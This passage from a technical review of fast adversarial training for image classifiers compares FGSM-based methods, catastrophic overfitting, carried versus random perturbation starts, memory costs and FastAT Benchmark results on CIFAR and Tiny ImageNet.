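De Jorge and colleagues measured how much the perturbations for one image vary over several epochs. They counted the directions needed to account for 90% of the variation, a number they call the effective rank. In epochs 2 to 8, before any method had collapsed, N-FGSM had the highest effective rank, followed by PGD-10, FGSM-RS and plain FGSM. The three single-step methods are in the same order in the one-coordinate model. PGD-10 was more varied than FGSM-RS and is also the stronger attack, so stronger attacks aren't always less varied. In the model, the trade-off between strength and variety arises from reusing an old perturbation.

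High variety can also be a sign of failure. After FGSM and FGSM-RS collapsed, their effective ranks rose well above those of PGD-10 and N-FGSM. Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli likewise found that variety under random starts rose to almost 1 after a collapse. Averaging variety over a whole run could therefore make a failed method look the most diverse.

PGD's perturbations of an image vary more than FGSM's from one visit to the next, but they vary less between images of the same class. In *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*, perturbations of images from the same class were less alike under FGSM training than under PGD training, but the model's predictions on the attacked images were much more alike under FGSM. The paper suggests that PGD's extra steps find directions that make sense for the whole class.

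The study concludes that a single step restricts the attack's directions and so causes collapse. But it found FGSM's perturbations more varied than PGD's, so its conclusion holds only if variety means variety in the model's responses. That may well be the more relevant kind, because a model that gives nearly the same prediction for all attacked images of a class may have learned a shortcut that works only against its training attack. The results are shown as curves for FGSM and PGD training and don't compare different starts.

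The study also added a training term to increase variety directly, rewarding the model when an image's gradient signs differ from a running average for its class. On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18 at 16/255, this prevented collapse and raised AutoAttack accuracy at the last checkpoint from 0.00% to 14.76% with a random start (FGSM-RS) and from 0.08% to 22.19% with a carried start (FGSM-MEP). This is the best evidence that sameness within a class contributes to collapse. The mechanism is unclear, though, because the derivative of a sign is zero almost everywhere, so the term as printed can't change the weights. The code presumably uses a smoother function.

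A test by Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli shows that strength and variety do not fully explain when training collapses. They drew two noise vectors, η₁ and η₂, measured the gradient at the mixture (1 − t)η₁ + tη₂, and added the step to η₁. At t = 0 this is FGSM-RS. A larger t moves the point where the attack measures its gradient farther from the point where it takes its step. Before any collapse, the rise in loss and the variety of the perturbations were almost the same for every t, but the runs with larger t collapsed earlier. Methods that carry starts over from the previous batch or epoch use the same point for both, as FGSM-RS does, while the printed rule for FGSM-UAP uses different points.

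### Do carried starts increase variety?

*Improving Fast Adversarial Training Paradigm* states that FGSM-MEP and batch momentum both make the training examples more diverse, but its only evidence is losses and accuracies. De Jorge and colleagues measured variety for zero starts, two kinds of noise and PGD, and Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli measured it for random starts. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism* examines FGSM-MEP but measures the distance between classes in their gradient signs. For both FGSM-RS and FGSM-MEP, those distances were clear at epoch 5 and had fallen to zero by epoch 20, after the collapse. None of these papers measures how much perturbations from a carried start differ between visits, so the claim of greater variety lacks direct evidence.

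The claim is probably wrong for a well-matched start. Reusing an image's own perturbation makes the next one resemble it, and variety in the model falls from 0.46 with random noise to 0.14. Batch momentum gives about 0.41, slightly less than noise. The claim could be true of FGSM-MEP if its code leaves the stored perturbations misaligned with the crops, since unmatched starts have a variety of 0.57 in the model. But the misalignment would also make the attack weaker than one started from random noise.

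*Initializing Perturbations in Multiple Directions for Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) treats reuse and variety as separate choices. Its method uses a dedicated procedure to diversify the start, and has one version that reuses the previous iteration's perturbation and another that begins from fresh noise. Researchers could also test strength and variety separately. They could save the weights and stored perturbations from two epochs of one run, attack the same images from each kind of start, and record the rise in loss as a measure of strength and the cosine between the two epochs' perturbations as a measure of variety. Comparing stored perturbations that are aligned with the images to ones that are misaligned would show how much of any difference comes from each image's own history.

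## Robustness, time and memory under equal conditions

The published scores for carried starts come from runs with different schedules, labels and averaging, so they can't be compared directly. In April 2026, Pan and Yao released the FastAT Benchmark to remove most of those differences. They rewrote over twenty methods in one codebase and trained them all under the same conditions.

Every model trains for 100 epochs in batches of 128 at a perturbation limit of 8/255, with a learning rate that rises and then falls. The network is a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and a close variant on Tiny ImageNet. Pan and Yao allow no extra training data and repeat each run with three random seeds. They also apply weight averaging (κ = 0.9995) and label smoothing of 0.4, which spreads 40% of the label's probability evenly over all classes. The correct class on CIFAR-10 then has a target of 64% instead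 of 100%.

The first table gives the CIFAR-10 results, with ± marking the standard deviation across seeds. FGSM-RS-CS is the random-start version of Zhao and colleagues' loss limit. Label information elimination training (LIET), a method from 2025, starts from one pattern per class.

| Method | Clean | AutoAttack | Minutes | Peak memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM-RS | 77.66% | 43.09 ± 5.33% | 32 | 1.39 GB |
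| N-FGSM | 78.59% | 47.77 ± 0.41% | 32 | 1.39 GB |
| Free training | 75.20% | 44.34 ± 0.17% | 33 | 1.40 GB |
| FGSM-RS-CS | 80.54% | 48.64 ± 0.38% | 30 | 1.95 GB |
| FGSM-MEP-CS | 83.55% | 45.35 ± 0.81% | 36 | 3.66 GB |
| FGSM-PCO | 84.69% | 48.52 ± 0.32% | 50 | 2.54 GB |
| FGSM-UAP, one start for all | 80.61% | 49.44 ± 0.14% | 43 | 1.40 GB |
| FGSM-UAP, one per class | 80.76% | 49.55 ± 0.22% | 45 | 1.40 GB |
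| FGSM-UAP, one per feature group | 80.64% | 49.73 ± 0.12% | 49 | 1.40 GB |
| FGSM-PGI | 79.72% | 49.89 ± 0.08% | 44 | 2.54 GB |
| LIET | 80.68% | 49.99 ± 0.15% | 43 | 1.40 GB |
| PGD with averaging | 82.36% | 50.49 ± 0.15% | 117 | 1.39 GB |

The second table covers the two harder datasets. Time and memory are for Tiny ImageNet.

| Method | CIFAR-100, clean / AutoAttack | Tiny ImageNet, clean / AutoAttack | Minutes | Peak memory |
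|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM-RS | 49.00% / 21.42% | 43.91% / 16.33% | 135 | 4.56 GB |
| N-FGSM | 53.22% / 24.86% | 47.50% / 18.79% | 136 | 4.56 GB |
| Free training | 48.98% / 21.76% | 36.06% / 13.51% | 138 | 4.57 GB |
| FGSM-RS-CS | 54.79% / 26.20% | 43.63% / 18.74% | 167 | 6.64 GB |
| FGSM-MEP-CS | 59.60% / 24.86% | 49.76% / 18.23% | 177 | 21.21 GB |
| FGSM-PCO | 64.45% / 19.97% | 59.67% / 11.24% | 256 | 13.84 GB |
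| FGSM-UAP, one start for all | 57.84% / 25.84% | 49.39% / 18.90% | 183 | 4.58 GB |
| FGSM-UAP, one per class | 55.12% / 25.85% | 47.22% / 19.19% | 202 | 4.60 GB |
| FGSM-UAP, one per feature group | 56.29% / 25.95% | 48.45% / 19.10% | 219 | 4.60 GB |
| FGSM-PGI | 56.61% / 26.29% | 47.89% / 19.55% | 187 | 18.57 GB |
| LIET | 50.47% / 26.64% | 44.80% / 19.88% | 191 | 4.61 GB |
| PGD with averaging | 57.62% / 26.90% | 48.07% / 19.77% | 476 | 4.56 GB |

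FGSM-PGI beats N-FGSM, the best plain random start, by 2.1 points on CIFAR-10, 1.4 on CIFAR-100 and 0.8 on Tiny ImageNet. The differences between seeds are too small to explain these leads. But N-FGSM trains in 27% less time and has no penalty term in its loss.

Averaged PGD is still ahead of FGSM-PGI, by 0.6 points on each CIFAR dataset and 0.2 on Tiny ImageNet, but takes about 2.6 times as long. With PGD-50 as the test attack on CIFAR-10, however, FGSM-PGI leads by 55.82% to 54.17%.

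Free training does poorly even with plenty of computation. It takes about as long as FGSM-RS but computes one gradient per replay rather than two per batch, which implies about 200 replays of each image. With eight replays per batch, the model would see only 25 different crops of each image, compared with 100 for the other methods. This may be why free training has the lowest clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet.

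Small differences in time mean little. FGSM-RS-CS does more work per batch than FGSM-RS, yet it finished slightly sooner on CIFAR-10.

### Why the gaps differ from the original papers

FGSM-PGI, which carries over its starting perturbation, beat FGSM-RS on CIFAR-10 by 11.9 points in Jia and colleagues' 2022 paper, 2.8 in Pan and colleagues' 2024 paper and 6.8 in the benchmark. FGSM-PGI scored between 48.97% and 49.89% each time. The lead varied mainly because FGSM-RS scored 37.07%, 46.14% and 43.09% respectively, depending on how much it had learned before it collapsed.

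The benchmark's figure for FGSM-RS probably averages two good runs and one bad one. If two seeds scored the same, a mean of 43.09% and a standard deviation of 5.33 would put them at 46% to 47% and the third at 36% to 37%. The higher score is close to the 46.14% from 2024, and the lower one is close to plain FGSM's 37.28% in the benchmark. The carried start's lead over a good FGSM-RS run would then be only 3 to 4 points.

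PGD training gained the most from equal conditions. In the 2024 comparison, FGSM-PGI scored slightly higher than PGD training, 48.97% to 48.68%, but that PGD model did not use averaging. In the benchmark, PGD training scores 50.49% with averaging and 44.33% without it. It is unclear why the score without averaging is 4.4 points below the earlier papers' result. On the two CIFAR datasets, none of the single-step methods Pan and Yao test beats PGD training with averaging, although they conclude that good single-step methods can match or surpass PGD training. On Tiny ImageNet, LIET beats PGD training with averaging by 0.11 points, which is within the variation between seeds.

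The benchmark reverses the robustness ranking that Zhao and colleagues reported for the methods with a loss limit. At 8/255, they reported 49.34% for FGSM-MEP-CS and 44.13% for the random-start version. In the benchmark, the random-start version is more robust on all three datasets, by 3.3 points on CIFAR-10, 1.3 on CIFAR-100 and 0.5 on Tiny ImageNet, though its clean accuracy is 3 to 6 points lower. Zhao and colleagues describe the limit as independent of the attack, so it should work with either start.

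Label smoothing may explain part of the reversal. The loss limit has a threshold of about 0.03, which Zhao and colleagues tuned on a loss that can fall to zero. With smoothed labels on CIFAR-10, even a perfect fit has a loss of 1.44, and the loss changes between epochs by different amounts than it does without smoothing. The benchmark paper doesn't mention retuning the threshold.

Using the same training recipe for every method may also be unfair to FGSM-PCO, because its attack step depends on the model's confidence, which label smoothing changes. The step shrinks to zero as confidence approaches 100%, but a model that fits the smoothed CIFAR-10 labels exactly has only 64% confidence, which leaves a step of 5.8/255. FGSM-PCO still did well on CIFAR-10, but on Tiny ImageNet it had nearly the highest clean accuracy in the benchmark and one of the lowest AutoAttack scores.

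### The penalties still differ

Pan and Yao standardised the training schedule but kept each method's own loss. FGSM-RS, N-FGSM and Free training have no penalty term. FGSM-PGI and the three versions of FGSM-UAP use the consistency penalty, and LIET penalises the difference between the outputs on clean and attacked images. FGSM-PGI and FGSM-RS therefore differ in both start and loss, and the penalty is the main reason FGSM-PGI takes 39% longer. In the 2022 ablation, the gap between the two starts shrank to 2.2 points when both used the penalty.

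Comparing the two methods with a loss limit, FGSM-MEP-CS and FGSM-RS-CS, may come closest to testing the start alone. Pan and Yao's FGSM-MEP-CS probably leaves out FGSM-PGI's penalty, because with the penalty it should take at least as long as FGSM-PGI, and it took 19% less time on CIFAR-10. If so, the two methods differ mainly in where the attack starts. FGSM-RS-CS, which uses the random start, gave the more robust model every time.

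### What it takes to store the starts

At four bytes per value, one perturbation for every training image takes

images × height × width × 3 colours × 4 bytes

FGSM-MEP needs two such arrays.

| Dataset | Training images | Values per image | One array | Two arrays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 3,072 | 0.61 GB | 1.23 GB |
| Tiny ImageNet | 100,000 | 12,288 | 4.9 GB | 9.8 GB |
| ImageNet, 224 × 224 | 1,281,167 | 150,528 | 771 GB | 1,542 GB |

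Storing perturbations in the padded image's coordinates, so that they stay aligned with the image after each crop, would raise memory use for CIFAR-10 to 0.96 GB per array.

On CIFAR-10, the measured memory is consistent with storing two arrays. On Tiny ImageNet, FGSM-PGI peaked at 18.57 GB and FGSM-RS at 4.56 GB. The 14.0 GB difference is over 4 GB more than two arrays need and close to the size of three, so the code may hold a temporary copy. Memory was also a problem for ATAS, which adds a separate step size per image to ATTA's stored starts. Teymourian and colleagues could not run it on Tiny ImageNet because it needed more memory than their RTX 4090 graphics card had.

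Much of this memory use is avoidable. Training needs only one batch of perturbations at a time, so the rest can stay in ordinary memory or on disk. With full-length steps, nearly every stored value soon becomes −ε, 0 or ε, so two bits are enough to store each one. The array for ImageNet would then take 48 GB instead of 771 GB, and the one for CIFAR-10 would take 38 MB. Huang and colleagues' method of shrinking each perturbation to 32 × 32 would reduce the ImageNet array to about 16 GB, even at four bytes per value. The benchmark measures only memory on the graphics card and tests none of these options.

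### LIET: one pattern per class

LIET, from *Mitigating Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training via Label Information Elimination* (2025), matches FGSM-PGI's robustness without storing anything per image. The paper builds on the idea that a one-step perturbation can reveal the correct label. The attack computes its gradient from that label, so a model can learn to read the label from the perturbation instead of learning to resist the attack. The paper found that after a collapse, adding one image's perturbation to another image makes the model much more likely to predict the label that the perturbation encodes.

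LIET tries to keep label information out of its training examples:

1. For each class, compute an FGSM perturbation on a plain grey image, using that class as the label.
2. For each batch, add the pattern for the correct class to the images or subtract it from them, with equal probability.
3. Compute the loss gradient there, and add a step of ε to the original image.
4. Update the model with a penalty on the difference between its outputs on clean and attacked images.

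LIET also replaces part of each pattern with random noise. On CIFAR-10, it uses ten patterns, which take up only 123 kilobytes, and recomputes them every ten batches. The start affects where the attack measures its gradient but is not part of the finished example, as in the printed rule for FGSM-UAP.

In the benchmark, LIET's robust accuracy is 0.10 points higher than FGSM-PGI's on CIFAR-10, which could be chance, and about a third of a point higher on CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet. Its clean accuracy is 6.1 points lower on CIFAR-100 and 3.1 points lower on Tiny ImageNet, so part of its lead on those two datasets may come from the usual tradeoff between robustness and clean accuracy.

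The paper suggests that label transfer could also explain why carried starts work. This is plausible because a perturbation left over from an earlier attack also contains label information. The model may learn to ignore such patterns when they are present at the start. But LIET changes the start, the penalty and the label smoothing together, so its accuracy alone doesn't confirm the explanation.

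LIET's advantage is much clearer in harder settings, which the benchmark leaves out. In tests by LIET's developers on CIFAR-10 at 16/255, LIET reached an AutoAttack accuracy of 25.22%, N-FGSM 22.50% and averaged PGD 25.09%, while FGSM-PGI fell to 0.11%. On CIFAR-100 with a Wide ResNet at 8/255, FGSM-PGI scored 1.54% in a single run, against 27.33% for LIET and 27.17% for N-FGSM. Wang's and Zhao's groups also saw FGSM-MEP collapse in similar settings. A ranking based on small networks at 8/255 therefore makes FGSM-PGI look more dependable than it is.

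### Catastrophic overfitting as weight drift

Pan later reported a better result than LIET's under the benchmark's protocol, using a method that draws a new random start for every batch. The method comes from a study of how the weights change during a collapse.

Pan trained a model with plain FGSM and saved both the current weights w and the averaged weights w̄ every 100 batches. Between two consecutive checkpoints, the PGD-10 accuracy of the current weights fell from 44% to 11%. The averaged weights stayed between 44% and 46% throughout. Pan then measured models along the straight line between the two sets of weights,

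w(α) = w̄ + α (w − w̄)

for twelve pairs of checkpoints, recomputing the attack at every point. The training loss stayed within 7.5% of its usual level all along each line. On the lines that ended at collapsed weights, PGD-10 accuracy fell by 69% to 77%, mostly in the last part of the way.

Pan concludes that collapse is a drift in a direction that barely affects the training loss. Moving that way doesn't raise the loss, so the optimiser doesn't correct it. The measurements fit this explanation but don't show why the drift begins. They also come from an FGSM run in which perturbations started from zero, so the results might differ if perturbations were carried over from earlier batches or epochs.

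Pan's argument for why the average survives is weaker. Pan assumes that the drift is stationary and concludes that the average drift shrinks over time while the drift of the current weights keeps growing. But a stationary drift doesn't keep growing, and if the weights follow a random walk, their average also drifts further and further. A simpler explanation is that the average responds slowly to changes in the weights. With κ = 0.9995, the weights from the 75 batches of a collapse make up less than 4% of the average when the collapse ends, and those from the following epoch add only about 17%.

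If averaging only delays collapse, the averaged weights should eventually collapse too, and they often do. On CIFAR-100, they collapsed in all nine runs that Pan could check, between 1 and 29 epochs after the current weights did. On CIFAR-10, they collapsed in only four of eleven runs, so something besides delay may protect them there.

### The reset and its evidence

Pan's remedy is to copy the averaged weights back into the model when robustness drops. After each epoch, the code measures PGD-10 accuracy on the validation images and resets the weights if accuracy is more than 8 points below the best so far. It resets them at most five times, at least three epochs apart. The benchmark already runs this validation attack to choose checkpoints. In a training setup without the attack, each run of it would add roughly a tenth of the computation in an FGSM-RS epoch.

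The loss for the underlying method is

L(θ, x, y) + (γ/B) ‖Z − Z′‖∗ + m ‖f(x) − f(x + δ)‖²

where B is the batch size, Z and Z′ hold the outputs for all the clean and attacked images in the batch, and ‖·‖∗ is the sum of a matrix's singular values. The weights γ and m grow during training. The ordinary loss uses only clean images, so the adversarial examples affect training only through the two penalties. This requires a third forward pass, and a run takes 1.05 hours, compared with 0.7 to 0.8 for the best methods with two passes and about 2 for PGD.

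| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM-PGI | 49.89% | 26.29% | 19.55% |
| Pan's method, fresh random start | 50.45% | 27.15% | 20.47% |
| PGD with averaging | 50.49% | 26.90% | 19.77% |

Pan's method is more robust than FGSM-PGI on all three datasets, and its clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 is nearly the same. Single-step methods therefore don't need a carried start to reach the highest robustness that any of them has achieved under this protocol. The comparison doesn't show that random starts are better, because the two methods also use different penalties.

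The gains also depend on tuning. With the penalty weight γ used for CIFAR-10, one run scored 11.20% on CIFAR-100 and another scored 7.80% on Tiny ImageNet. Pan found better weights for each dataset in small sweeps and reports the sweep results as AutoAttack accuracies, apparently on the test images. If Pan used those accuracies to choose the weights, the final result is slightly inflated.

All four CIFAR-10 runs with resets available succeeded, but this is weaker evidence for the reset than it seems. Without resets, two of the four seeds collapsed. With resets available, one of those two triggered several and finished at 50.61%. The other finished at 50.40% without triggering any, so chance differences between its two runs must have prevented the collapse. Pan notes that even adding measurements can change which seeds collapse.

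The first seed alone makes a strong case for the reset. When Pan raised the threshold from 8 to 10 points, training was identical until epoch 18, but the reset then came one epoch too late and the run ended at 7.94%. A reset at a fixed epoch, with no detection, gave 49.99%. But the reset can't protect every method. With plain FGSM, it reached only 38.34% because the average was drifting too. Pan estimates that four runs without a collapse are compatible with a true collapse rate of up to 53%.

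One result in Pan's appendix bears on the value of carried starts. Pan argues that a penalty should compare the attacked image with the clean one, because comparing it with the starting point, as FGSM-PGI does, encourages gradient masking and "destroys the robust region". Yet a table in the appendix lists an AutoAttack accuracy of 49.85% for a version whose penalty is "anchored at the init point". The warning may refer to versions with stronger penalties, since three such runs in the same table ended below 8%, but Pan doesn't explain the difference.

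The 49.85% comes from one seed, with a fresh random start, weight averaging and a penalty measured from that start. This is close to the experiment missing from the comparisons of FGSM-PGI and FGSM-UAP, and the score is 0.04 points below FGSM-PGI's 49.89%. The two methods may differ in other parts of the loss, and one run isn't conclusive. Still, the result suggests that on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, noise does as well as a stored history when the rest of the training is similar.

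### SORA and results on other data

SORA also uses fresh noise, but its scores aren't directly comparable with the benchmark's. Teymourian and colleagues, who proposed SORA, followed Wong and colleagues' training setup and did not test FGSM-PGI.

SORA draws a random step for each pixel, up to a maximum that depends on how much the gradient changes during the attack:

α_max step = min( 2ε, 0.02/(1 − v) )

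Here v is a running average that equals 1 when the gradient at the finished example matches the gradient at the start. The attack doesn't clip the result to ε. At 8/255, the maximum stays at 2ε as long as v is above 0.68. On CIFAR-10, the maximum stayed at 2ε after a few early batches, which makes SORA much like N-FGSM with a different noise distribution. The two methods' scores on that dataset are nearly identical.

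The table gives AutoAttack accuracy with a ResNet-18. PathMNIST and TissueMNIST are collections of small medical images.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | PathMNIST | TissueMNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM-RS | 14.15% | 1.50% | 0.06% |
| N-FGSM | 43.96% | 9.15% | 48.40% |
| ATAS | 38.06% | 0.68% | 28.40% |
| SORA | 43.97% | 38.94% | 47.36% |
| Two-step PGD | 42.24% | 42.36% | 47.15% |
| PGD-10 | 46.46% | 48.41% | 48.66% |

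The low CIFAR-10 score for FGSM-RS is an average over seeds with very different results. Two runs at zero and one at 42% would produce its standard deviation of 20.01 points.

Adapting the step clearly helps on PathMNIST, where SORA is nearly 30 points ahead of N-FGSM. Two-step PGD does better still, but it uses three pairs of forward and backward passes per batch instead of two. Free training, which carries its perturbations from batch to batch, reached 25.52%, also well above N-FGSM.

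ATAS is the only method in the comparison that stores a start for every image, and it failed on PathMNIST. But its CIFAR-10 score is 7 points below the 45.38% that Huang and colleagues published, with a clean accuracy of 87.23%, so the comparison's settings may not have suited it. No one has published results for FGSM-PGI on these medical datasets.
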